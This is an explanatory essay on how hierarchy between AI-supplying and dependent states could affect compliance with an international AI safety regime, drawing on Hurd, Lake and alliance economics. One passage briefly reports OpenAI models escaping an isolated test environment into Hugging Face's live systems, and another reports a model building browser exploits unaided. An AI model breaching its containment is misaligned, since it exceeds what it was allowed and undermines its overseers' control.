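# Hierarchy in an international AI safety regime and its effect on compliance

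## What hierarchy and compliance mean, and who depends on whom for AI

An international AI safety regime would consist of rules that governments use to jointly limit the harm artificial intelligence can do, along with the organisations and practices that support those rules. Governments already run such regimes for nuclear material and civil aviation. A very small number of countries supply AI to nearly everyone else. People in almost 150 countries use the technology, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it. If these two countries wrote the rules, together or separately, most other governments would have to accept them as a condition of supply.

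Suppose a government uses an AI model to answer tax enquiries, run part of its hospital administration and defend some of its networks, and an American company hosts that model in American data centres. The US government then announces that foreign public bodies will keep their access only if their governments report serious AI incidents and stop the resale of advanced chips. The customer government did not help set these conditions, though it may think they are sensible. It may comply because its services would otherwise stop, pass the required law but hire nobody to enforce it, or start testing a Chinese model. Whether such governments would follow the rules, and for how long, depends partly on the kind of relationship they have with the supplier.

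In this example, the United States is a provider state, meaning a state with legal power over firms that supply advanced AI chips or frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Its customer is a dependent state, meaning one whose government and economy rely on chips or models that another state controls. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. Its "producer states" are in practice the United States and China, and its "dependent states" are all the others, "to varying degrees".

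### Hierarchy as accepted authority

Scholars of international relations usually begin from anarchy, by which they mean the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. In a hierarchy, one state has some authority over another's policies, meaning that the other state accepts its right to command. Anarchy and hierarchy can coexist. The world may have no government while one state regularly takes instructions from another on defence but on nothing else.

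Hierarchy therefore comes in degrees and varies by issue. A provider state that sells chips without conditions has no authority over its customer's AI policy. It has a little if the customer accepts a ban on resale, more if the customer accepts foreign rules on who may rent the chips, and a great deal if the customer lets a foreign agency decide which models its ministries may run. In each case, the customer may still ignore the provider's views on privacy or copyright.

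Writers on AI often use "hierarchy" more loosely. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, sorts countries into three tiers by their capacity to produce compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI models. The United States and China are the "architects". India, the European Union and several Gulf states are among the "aspiring builders", and most other countries belong to the "peripheries". These tiers describe unequal power. Ereli borrows the idea of structural power, the capacity to set the framework within which others must act, from the political economist Susan Strange. Such power can shape a country's choices without the country receiving any orders. Hierarchy in the strict sense requires one side to issue a rule and the other to think it right to obey, whereas a state on the lowest tier may take orders from nobody.

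That second element is legitimacy, the belief that one ought to obey a rule or a ruler, apart from fear or advantage. A government that keeps a rule only because the United States could cut off its supply is acting under coercion, though its conduct may look the same as that of a government that accepts the rule. The difference is likely to show later, when the supplier stops monitoring compliance or a second supplier becomes available.

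Treaties can also make states legally unequal. The United Nations Charter gives five states a permanent seat and a veto in the Security Council, and an AI treaty could similarly reserve seats for provider states. But hierarchy can exist without such a clause. A provider state can use its own export law to set conditions without any treaty. Even if a treaty gives every member one vote, the members with chips may still decide what the others do.

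### Compliance and the ways of falling short

Compliance is behaviour that matches a rule, whatever the motive. If a regime requires data centres to record who rents large blocks of AI chips, and the data centres in a country keep those records, the country complies, even if its tax office wanted the records anyway. Paper compliance means adopting a rule in law without applying it in practice. For example, a country might pass the record-keeping law and tell the other members so, but employ nobody to read the records.

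Free-riding means benefiting from safety that others pay for without sharing the cost. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026 a British and an American government institute jointly measured how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could break into computer networks. Any country with banks and hospitals online benefits from the result, but almost none paid for the test. It may be unfair to call a poor state a free-rider when nobody has asked it to contribute, but the shortage of money for such tests is the same.

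Defection is breaking or leaving the rules, openly or in secret, including by moving to another supplier. Chip smuggling is the best-documented AI example. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 of them in 2024 and 2025 alone. The smugglers are companies and middlemen, so a state along the route defects only insofar as its officials help or look away, which is hard to establish. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but it doesn't show whether Malaysian officials knowingly allowed the trade, lacked the staff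 to stop it or did not know about it.

### The layers of dependence

A country can depend on foreign AI at several layers, and a supplier can cut off access to some layers much faster than others. The lowest layer is chips. The American firm Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs. Each firm sits at a chokepoint, a position in a supply network from which one state can cut others off. Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore have some leverage over chips, although both rely on other countries for frontier models.

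A provider state cuts off chips by refusing export licences. Chips already delivered keep working, so the customer's services continue, but its computing capacity stops growing. Additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. If the total stock grows at roughly that pace, a country that can buy no new chips will have 40 per cent of its original share of world compute after one year and 16 per cent after two. Its share will be lower still because some of its chips will have failed.

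Many governments own few AI chips and rent them in cloud data centres. The provider state can order the cloud company to close an account, which takes days or less. The customer then loses the machines, though it may still have its data if it kept copies. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, argue that a state can impose its rules more easily on computers inside its own borders, because enforcement abroad is difficult and other states may contest it. But the owner's home government also has some power over the data centre through the company. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, count connections by territory and by company headquarters separately. They link companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain and Swiss territory to one. For Vietnam, they count one position by headquarters and four by territory.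 They add that neither kind of connection is enough to establish government control.

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the trained parameters, or weights, and lets customers send requests over the internet. Customers therefore have no copy to run if they are cut off. Service can stop within hours once the operator closes the interface. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide after an American export order. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that customers usually have no contractual remedy, because a provider that the law forbids to supply the service has not breached its contract.

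Open-weight models are at the other extreme, because anyone can download the weights and run them without the developer's permission, and no government can recall the copies. China could still withhold its next generation of models, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that states which treat Chinese releases as insurance against Washington are exposed if Beijing changes its mind. Running an open-weight model also requires chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes in a common compressed format that uses half a byte for each. Holding them in memory takes 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. A ministry could afford enough chips to run one copy, but serving a whole population would take many times more, so states that rely on open-weight models still depend on chip suppliers.

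### How concentrated the supply is

Estimates of national shares differ according to what they count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The concentration is increasing. 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent. It also reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but a smaller share of computing power because it relies more heavily on weaker chips.

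Ownership is more lopsided. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That count leaves out smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's total by Epoch AI's median estimate. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the compute used for frontier systems, somewhat more than the 82 per cent located in the two countries by Epoch AI's figures. American ownership of data centres in other countries may account for part of the difference.

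The best map of the cloud layer is the census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues of the six largest cloud companies, three American and three Chinese. It dates from October 2023, so the numbers will have risen since. The companies offered 187 cloud regions (clusters of data centres that a customer can choose by place) in 39 countries and territories, only 30 of which had regions with AI chips. China had 27 such regions, the United States 22 and the rest of the world 52. This count makes China's position look stronger than it was, because its sites mostly offered a chip from 2017. Of the nine regions with the H100, the most powerful chip at the time, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. More than 150 members of the United Nations had no cloud region from any of the six companies. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call a country with no public cloud AI compute a "Compute Desert".

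The leading models come from the same two countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, took first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability with 174, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is close behind and on some measures level. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on another index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, above GPT-6 Astra at 53 and below only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

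The lag of open-weight models behind the leading closed ones matters to dependent states because it is roughly what a government gives up by moving from an American hosted model to one that nobody can switch off, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index that puts models of different years on one scale. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

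Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average of four months on its own index since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cybersecurity scores that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A government that switches to an open-weight model therefore loses little if it wants to translate forms, but more if it wants to defend networks, where it would be perhaps half a year behind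 the best closed models and attackers may have the newer tool.

Countries have no comparable alternative to American chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. American leverage through hosted models therefore works quickly but is fairly easy to escape, while leverage through chips works slowly but is very hard to escape. A safety regime that relied on threats to withdraw models would probably lead more countries to defect to Chinese suppliers than one that relied on chips.

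### What a regime could require

A safety standard is a required practice meant to limit harm from AI. Some standards bind the companies that develop frontier models, and others bind countries that only host the computers or use the models.

| Standard | Who must act | What it asks of a government with no frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Developers | Nothing, unless it helps to pay for the tests |
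| Reporting accidents in training and testing | Developers | Nothing |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Developers, and data centres that store the weights | Security rules for any such data centre on its soil |
| Tracking chips and blocking their resale | Importers and host countries | Customs checks and access for inspectors |
| Recording who rents large amounts of compute | Data centres | A law, and staff to audit the records |
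| Refusing to run models that fail the standard | Data centres | A law, and some way of telling what is running |
| Containing AI agents and reporting accidents in use | Ministries, companies and other users | Rules for its own offices, and a body to receive reports |

Most dependent states have no frontier developer, so the first two rows would require almost nothing of them. Their signing a rule on testing before release would be very little evidence of their willingness to obey, and a count of compliant states that included such rules would overstate compliance. Standards for hosts and users would test that willingness. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe several that a host state could enforce when a customer's software and data arrive at a data centre, including common security standards, record-keeping for the government and checks on the identity of developers.

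Provider states have reason to want these rules, because a rule on developers loses much of its force once anyone can download a capable model. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. Once such a model is available for download, states can regulate only where it runs or who runs it. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, reached the live systems of another firm, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski, who consider accidents like this one, similarly conclude that much of the near-term risk lies in how organisations deploy and contain models, and any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model.

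Enforcing host and user rules takes inspectors, customs officers and engineers. Poorer governments often lack them, so their compliance is more likely to exist only on paper, even when they are willing to comply. These rules are also harder for the provider state to check. It can send officials to a developer in California, but to check a data centre abroad it needs the host's consent or some technical signal. The proposed Chip Security Act in the United States would require the location of exported AI chips to be verified. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined five groups of verification methods, and only physical inspection and a timing method passed all their criteria. The timing method estimates a chip's distance from trusted servers by how long signals take to travel between them. In the researchers' simulations, it was the cheaper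 way to find diverted chips. It could help a provider state enforce a ban on resale, but it would not show which model a chip is running or who has rented it. For the other host rules, the provider state would still depend on what the host government chose to report.

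## Theories of why states obey other states

A provider state that cannot see who rents chips in a foreign data centre depends on the host government having its own reasons to keep records of them. Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, distinguishes three reasons a government might obey a rule: it fears punishment (coercion), it thinks the rule serves its interests (self-interest), or it believes that it ought to obey (legitimacy). Hurd adds that these rarely occur in pure form.

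Coercion and self-interest are easy to confuse because a government that obeys out of fear weighs gains and losses, just as a self-interested one does. Hurd's distinction is that coercion leaves the weaker party worse off than before, whereas a self-interested party takes the best option available to it, even if someone else has removed better ones.

Suppose a country could earn $10 million a year by breaking a rule against letting its data centres serve anonymous customers, but would lose $100 million if the United States found out and stopped chip deliveries. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the expected loss is $20 million, so the country obeys the rule. If the United States cuts its inspection budget and the chance falls to one in twenty, the expected loss is $5 million and cheating becomes profitable. Hurd therefore expects a system built on coercion to spend heavily on surveillance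 and still get little compliance when nobody is looking. Each use of force also causes resentment, so the enforcer has to use more force next time.

A country will go on keeping rental records after the inspectors leave if its own tax office wants them. But governments that comply out of self-interest recalculate constantly, and Hurd expects them to abandon an arrangement as soon as another promises more. A government that thinks a rule is legitimate has made it part of how it sees its own interests, so it follows the rule out of habit and has to make a special decision to break it.

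| Motive | If monitoring weakens | If a better supplier appears |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The state breaks the rule once the expected penalty is smaller than the gain | It leaves when the new supplier can replace whatever the old one would cut off |
| Self-interest | It keeps the rule while the rule itself brings benefits | It leaves if the new terms are better |
| Legitimacy | It keeps the rule, at least for some time | It depends on whether the state believes in the rule or in the supplier |

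A safety regime gains more when states believe in its rules than when they only accept the leading state's authority, because belief in a rule can survive a change of AI supplier. A government that believes states ought to report AI accidents will probably keep reporting them after it switches to Chinese models. One that thinks the reporting rule is pointless, but accepts that the United States is entitled to lead on security, will report only while it remains aligned with the United States.

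Observers cannot tell from a compliance rate why states comply. Hurd considers other evidence, such as the reasons leaders give, their excuses for breaking rules, and whether other powers defend a threatened institution, and finds none of it conclusive. The arrival of a rival supplier is a better test. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro was such a test for models, but chips have not had one, so a country's continued use of American chips reveals almost nothing about its motives.

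### Authority as an exchange

David Lake has the best-developed theory of how one state could come to think another is entitled to command it. Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, bases the theory on relational authority, which grows out of an exchange between a ruler and the ruled. He rejects the idea that authority must come from law. Arnold Schwarzenegger, for example, became governor of California under an existing constitution. No constitution stands above states, so on the legal view no state can have authority over another.

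The exchange begins when a dominant state supplies order. Lake follows the scholar Hedley Bull in defining order as some security against violence, some assurance about property and an expectation that others will keep their promises. Maintaining order takes substantial resources, so the dominant state makes demands. The subordinate state gives up its freedom on certain issues and complies because it values the order more than the freedom. It also comes to see the demands as necessary for the order and therefore rightful. From then on, the dominant state has a right to command and to punish disobedience, and the subordinate has a duty to obey.

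Lake describes the result as an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by stopping while the other continues. A dominant state that fails to protect its subordinates loses their acceptance, and a subordinate that stops complying puts its protection at risk. In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake (2007) found that subordinates spend less on defence than comparable states, which is one sign that they value the exchange.

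A state strong enough to protect others can exploit them. If the United States can make a country police chip resale, it can use the same threat to demand lower taxes on American cloud companies. A government that foresees this will hesitate to become dependent, or will look for a way out. The dominant state therefore has to commit to limits on its power to get willing followers. In *Theorising Hierarchies*, Zarakol observes that most research on bargained hierarchies concerns this incentive for self-restraint. Lake and John Ikenberry, another theorist of American leadership, trace it to the leader's need for its followers' acceptance. Bukovansky and colleagues put more weight on norms of right conduct and the expectation that great powers will answer for their actions.

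American policy after 1945 is the usual example. Jentleson (2023) credits the United States with "strategic restraint", such as fighting the Korean War under a United Nations command, that helped make the post-war order legitimate and increased American power. He also calls the country both an abider and an abuser of the rules, because it broke them when that seemed worthwhile in its competition with the Soviet Union. So restraint does not have to be perfect to win acceptance, though it is hard to say how much rule-breaking other states will tolerate.

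In Lake's account, authority is never a relation between a ruler and a single subject, because the ruler can punish one dissenter only if enough of the other subjects see the punishment as enforcement rather than aggression. Lake's example is Cuba. In 1962 the Organization of American States (OAS) declared Marxism-Leninism incompatible with the inter-American system, and only Cuba voted against. In 1964 the OAS told its members to break off diplomatic relations with Cuba and stop all trade except in food and medicine. It lifted these sanctions in 1975 and did not follow when the United States imposed tougher ones from 1981. American power over Cuba had not shrunk much by then, but Cuba's neighbours no longer endorsed using it this way.

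The same reasoning gives a test of American authority over AI. Suppose the United States stops selling chips to a country that has resold them to China. If other countries that buy American chips tighten their customs checks on that country, they are treating the American decision as rightful. If their trading companies offer to carry the chips by another route and their governments knowingly allow it, the United States has power over them but not much authority.

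A dominant state also spends less on each subordinate state when it has more of them. The largest costs of Lake's military order are bases and forces, and once a dominant state has them in a region, it can protect a second country for much less than the first. It can therefore ask each country to give up less autonomy. AI has similar economies of scale, since a government institute that has tested a model once can send the results to fifty countries as easily as to one. Mutual reinforcement may be weaker with AI, though, because Lake expects it among states that are in the same region or otherwise identify with one another. Kenya and Poland may both depend on American models without either caring how the United States treats the other.

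Lake also reports a case that fits his theory badly. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) built a regional security order almost entirely outside American hierarchy, partly to keep outsiders away. ASEAN lost momentum after the economic crisis of the late 1990s, but it shows that states can sometimes create order among themselves without a dominant state to supply it.

### Rule through a favoured group

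Lake first described the contract as one between a dominant state and the citizens of the subordinate state taken together. His later work distinguishes between citizens of the subordinate state who gain from the relationship and those who lose. In *Indirect Rule*, he defines indirect rule as an arrangement in which an allied group within a client state adopts the policies a dominant state prefers, in return for the dominant state's support.

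The underlying model, from Lake's *How to Run an Empire* (2020), places policy on a line from 0 to 1. The domestic opposition wants 0, the dominant state wants 1 and the allied group wants something in between. For AI, 0 could stand for no foreign inspection of data centres and 1 for full access by American inspectors. The allied group might be the digital ministry and the local cloud companies, which would rather avoid inspections but need chips.

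Without outside help, the policy is x = λπ, where π is the group's political effort and λ is its leader's competence. With an effort of 0.5 and a competence of 0.8, the policy is 0.4, which might mean inspections with a month's notice. The dominant state can add support γ, and the policy becomes x = λ(π + γ). Support of 0.25 raises the policy to 0.6. Part of γ helps the group hold down its opponents, and the rest is a side payment for going further than it would like. When the support stops, the policy drops back to 0.4.

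The dominant state could use force instead. Lake is writing about war, but the same algebra applies to cutting off supply. Let p be the chance that the cut-off works, c the loss it causes the dominant state, and σ the value of what that state has at risk. If a failed cut-off gains it nothing, the attempt is worth pσ − c. The least it will accept without trying is a policy x of equal worth, so xσ = pσ − c and x = p − c/σ. With p at 0.7, c at 0.2 and σ at 1, it will accept 0.5. If Washington comes to think twice as much is at stake, it will hold out for 0.6. If instead a rival supplier lowers p to 0.4, it will accept 0.2. Greater fear of AI in the provider state should therefore lead to harsher demands, unless its customers find another supplier.

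Indirect rule looks more legitimate when the domestic group allied with the foreign power is large. A small group can carry out the foreign power's wishes only by autocratic means, and most of the population sees the hierarchy as illegitimate. A large group can win elections, so indirect rule through it may look like ordinary voluntary cooperation. Lake contrasts two leaders who worked with the United States, Adolfo Díaz, who was twice president of Nicaragua between 1911 and 1929, and Konrad Adenauer, who was chancellor of West Germany from 1949 to 1963.

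In a review of the book, Fordham describes the drawbacks of indirect rule. Keeping the favoured group in office can be expensive, the group may drag its foreign patron into unwanted conflicts, and the losing side comes to resent the patron. He also thinks the case studies show processes other than indirect rule, so the model should not be treated as the whole explanation.

In an AI regime, compliance could therefore collapse after an election even if the provider has changed nothing, because the ministry and the cloud companies have lost office or influence. An evenly divided country would probably comply only on paper, because the allied group has enough votes to pass an inspection law but the opposition can block funding for inspectors.

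### Consent under threat

Critics who see hierarchy as disguised coercion can question how Lake measures acceptance. He treats a government's long-run failure to diversify its trading partners as tacit acceptance of the dominant state's influence, and therefore as a sign of legitimacy. But the government may have had no other options. By this measure, a country that has bought only Nvidia chips for five years would count as accepting American authority, although nobody else could have supplied it. Dependence may also explain the votes against Cuba, since the governments that cast them traded with the United States and some owed it their survival. When American troops entered the Dominican Republic in 1965, the OAS created a joint peace force within days, but the Latin American contingent never reached 14 per cent of the American numbers. The contributing governments may have endorsed the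 intervention, or they may have depended on the United States and sent as few troops as they safely could.

A deeper version of the objection comes from republican political theory, which defines freedom as non-domination. A person is unfree on this view if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that someone is kind and never does. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit extends the idea to whole peoples, arguing that they should not be dominated by other states, international agencies or multinational corporations. Alexander Lanoszka's *Beyond consent and coercion* (2013) applies republican theory to international hierarchies.

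On this view, it is better to classify relationships by whether the stronger party can now act as it pleases than by whether the weaker state agreed to them. West Germany came under American authority through defeat and occupation, but it later had a seat in an alliance with agreed procedures. A finance ministry that willingly signs a contract for an American-hosted model has consented to every clause, yet Washington can still end the service overnight.

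In *Republican International Relations*, Wood sees only two remedies for domination: making all nations equally powerful, or uniting them under a global sovereign that protects the weak. Neither is achievable for AI in the foreseeable future, but domination comes in degrees. A provider that must give six months' notice, state its reasons and face a panel before it cuts anyone off can still do harm, though much less freely.

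Lake replies to the critics that authority and coercion can coexist. Every ruler punishes, and what matters is whether the community regards the punishment as rightful. Hurd adds that many governments now widely accepted, perhaps including all modern liberal democracies, began by force. Both replies are fair, but the critics still have the stronger argument where the threat of coercion has never weakened, which so far includes nearly every case involving chips.

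### Status and roles that nobody chose

Other scholars doubt that states ever bargained over hierarchy. Their survey of the field, *Hierarchies in World Politics* (Bially Mattern and Zarakol 2016), sorts theories of hierarchy by the mechanism they propose. In a logic of trade-offs, which covers Lake's contract, actors agree to an unequal arrangement because it is useful. In a logic of positionality, actors' places in a ranking give them roles that shape what they do. In a logic of productivity, the hierarchy produces the actors themselves, including what they want and what they think possible.

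Zarakol describes hierarchies under the third logic, the most radical, as deep structures of organised inequality that nobody designed and that are hard to renegotiate. She cites David Campbell's argument that the language of American foreign policy has created both the national identity that the policy defends and many of the dangers that seem to threaten it. Some bargains also seem to depend on such structures. David Kang explains the order around China between 1368 and 1841 as an implicit bargain, but China's neighbours valued what China offered because they already shared much of its Confucian culture.

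Applied to AI, the argument would run roughly as follows. A few states have the role of testing and certifying models, and the rest receive the results. Officials in a dependent state trained on the tools of the certifying state it relies on, and they use its tests. When the certifying state classes help with bioweapons as a safety problem and the loss of clerical jobs as an economic one, those officials may take the distinction as a technical fact and never notice that another country could have drawn it differently. Their government then obeys without anyone issuing an order or offering a reward.

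This would explain some behavior that a contract cannot. Governments may copy a safety standard that nobody asked them to adopt, because having a safety institute marks a state as modern. They may also reject generous terms because accepting them would confirm their low rank. Changing suppliers would still leave them subordinate if China took over the American role.

The account's weakness is that almost any behaviour seems to fit it. It also does not easily explain why two neighbouring countries with the same rank and the same training may treat an inspection rule quite differently. A bargaining theorist can at least look for differences in what each was offered. Deep structure is more useful for explaining who gets to make the offer, an influence that Zarakol notes research on bargained hierarchy has mostly overlooked.

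### Fair procedure and good results

A government may think a rule legitimate because of how it was made or because of what it achieves. Political scientists often call these input and output legitimacy, and Hurd's definition allows for both. A rule can have one without the other. For example, a testing standard that American officials wrote alone might prevent many more accidents than one that 150 governments adopted by vote.

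Under Lake's contract, the subordinate obeys in return for an order it values, so the provider's authority depends mainly on results. Success is hard to confirm in AI safety, because it means that something bad has not happened. If no AI-assisted attack shuts down a country's hospitals for five years, the provider's rules may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. Failures are far easier to see, so a provider would gain credit slowly and could lose it in a single accident.

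Compliance based on fair procedure is less vulnerable to bad luck. A government that had a vote, heard the reasons for a rule and could appeal may keep following it after a bad year, much as losing parties accept elections. But fair procedure takes time, and open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. A standard that takes two years to negotiate could cover abilities that anyone can download by the time it is agreed.

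Minatti (2024), in *Legitimate governance in international politics*, warns against deciding in advance what the sources of legitimacy are. The warning applies here because some 190 potential members may judge the regime by different standards. One government may care chiefly about its vote, while another may care only whether its hospitals stay online and regard a long negotiation as negligence.

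### What a provider state could offer

Bull's three elements of order have rough equivalents in AI. Security against violence would mean warnings, tests and software repairs that protect a country from AI-assisted attacks. Assurance about property would cover chips a country has bought and data it keeps on foreign machines. Keeping promises would mean that access does not end without good cause.

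Of these, protection is the hardest to trade for compliance, because once a provider has tested a model and published the results, even a country that ignores every rule can read them. Access to chips and models is the natural reward because it is easy to withhold, but dependent states already pay for it. A country that has paid the market price for 10,000 chips may see a list of obligations that comes afterward as an extra demand rather than as its share in a common order. The provider would have a better claim to obedience if it offered something that customers could not buy, such as early warning of a dangerous model or engineers to help after an attack.

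Private firms would have to do much of this work. American companies test the models, watch for misuse, repair the software and close accounts, and they could supply these services on their government's behalf, as contractors build military bases. But they cannot guarantee that the services will continue. Anthropic may intend to serve a foreign hospital for ten years, but another export order like that of June 2026 could stop it. A firm might also leave a country because the market is too small, and the dependent state would probably not care that Washington had no part in the decision. For the exchange to work, the provider state would have to guarantee a minimum level of service and compel or pay its firms to deliver it.

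A guarantee matters only if the provider would lose something by breaking it. Possible commitments differ a good deal in how large that loss would be and in how much power to punish they leave the provider.

| Commitment by the provider | How it could go back on it | What it could still use as punishment |
|---|---|---|
| A public statement that it will not cut off access arbitrarily | Make another statement | Everything |
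| A national law requiring notice and a hearing | Amend the law or declare an emergency | Everything, after a delay |
| Approval by a panel that includes dependent states | Defy the panel in front of its other customers | Whatever the panel approves |
| Delivery of chips to data centres that foreigners own | It cannot take them back | Future chips and repairs |
| A copy of the model weights for the customer to run | It cannot take them back | Future models |

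Physical guarantees of access are the strongest, but they also weaken enforcement the most, because a customer with its own copy of a model can keep using it after breaking every safety rule. Under Lake's theory, a dominant state must both restrain itself and punish, and the panel comes closest to allowing both of all the commitments in the table. It would turn a provider's grievance into a collective decision, as the OAS did with an American grievance over Cuba. It would also show the provider when it had lost support.

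The provider could ignore the panel, and US domestic politics make that more likely than it once was. Lake (2018), in *International Legitimacy Lost?*, argued that American and European interests had been drifting apart for decades and that a nationalist coalition was challenging the internationalist one that had governed since the Second World War. He saw Donald Trump as a symptom of these changes, not their cause, which implies that a new president would not reverse them. By September 2025, Patrick, in *League of Nations Redux?*, was writing of America's "abdication of multilateral leadership". A dependent government that shares this view will discount any American promise that a later administration could cancel, and will prefer to have chips on its own soil.

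### When the provider is also the source of the danger

In Lake's main examples, the dominant state protects others from a third party. The United States shielded Western Europe from the Soviet Union and restrained West Germany on behalf of Germany's neighbours. In AI, the protecting state's own companies build the systems that could do the harm. The models that got into Hugging Face's systems escaped from OpenAI's own tests, and customers abroad could not have prevented this by keeping better rental records.

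The contract could still hold despite this, because Lake's dominant states also endanger their followers. A country that hosts American bases becomes a target for America's enemies, as Saudi Arabia did in the 1991 Gulf War, and it risks being drawn into wars it could have avoided. Governments have accepted such risks when they valued the protection more, just as citizens accept police forces that sometimes hurt innocent people.

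An ally that hosts a foreign base can usually make itself less of a target by leaving the alliance and closing the base. A country that gives up American AI would avoid accidents with American agents in its own ministries, but an escaped model, or a criminal using one, could still reach its banks over the internet. Let B be the benefit of supply and protection, C the cost of compliance, O the value of the best alternative and H the harm that the country faces either way. Staying is worth B − C − H, and leaving is worth O − H. The country therefore stays whenever B − C is greater than O, and H does not affect the choice, however large it is.

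A provider could therefore be careless with its own laboratories without losing customers. They would keep obeying out of self-interest, in Hurd's sense of choosing the best of a limited set of options. But they would be unlikely to think it right to obey a state that demanded inspections of their data centres and refused inspections of its own developers, so their compliance would end when a better supplier appeared.

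Lake's contract thus applies fairly well to dangers that start with the customers, such as chip resale or badly contained agents, and to dangers from a third country. When the danger starts with the provider, its restraint is more than a condition for selling protection, because the other states mainly need it to control its own developers. They cannot tell from outside whether it is doing so, so they would need the right to examine its tests and perhaps to delay a release. Zarakol's account of Bukovansky and colleagues offers a partial model, in which international society gives powerful states special responsibilities and expects them to answer for how they carry them out. Since authority varies by issue, Lake's theory allows a regime in which the United States commands its customers on chip resale and answers to them on the testing of frontier models.

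## Theories of free-riding and defection

Under relational authority, a government that accepts the right of the United States to make rules about AI has a reason to obey them, but it may still be tempted to leave the burden of keeping them to other governments. Economists have studied this temptation since the 1960s, at first in military alliances. Their theories differ on whether the strong state or the weak ones end up carrying the burden, and on how much harm a small state does when it contributes nothing.

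### Who pays for protection that everyone enjoys

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, addressed a common complaint that the United States was paying too much of the cost of NATO. Some people attributed the imbalance to American virtue or irresponsible allies. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that it would occur even if every ally considered only its own interests, because an alliance produces a public good. A public good is a benefit that the supplier cannot withhold from people who have not paid, or can extend to one more user at almost no cost. American forces that deterred a Soviet attack on West Germany also protected Luxembourg, whatever Luxembourg spent.

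Their model has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. A unit of defence costs both the same, but Big Atlantis has more to protect and values each unit more. Suppose Big Atlantis would buy ten units on its own and Little Atlantis four. If both kept buying these amounts as allies, they would share fourteen units, and the last few would be worth less to either country than they cost, so both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total reaches ten, the amount it would have bought anyway. Little Atlantis then has far more than it would have bought alone, so it buys none. The result is less extreme if Little Atlantis spends some of its savings on defence, but Big Atlantis still pays more than its share. The alliance also has too little defence, because Big Atlantis ignores what an eleventh unit would be worth to Little Atlantis.

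Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on 1964 figures for fourteen NATO members. The United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This is moderate support from very few countries. The correlation falls to 0.19 without the United States and Luxembourg, and rises to 0.73 if only Portugal is left out. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent, more than anyone except the United States, and some of its forces were suppressing an independence movement in Angola.

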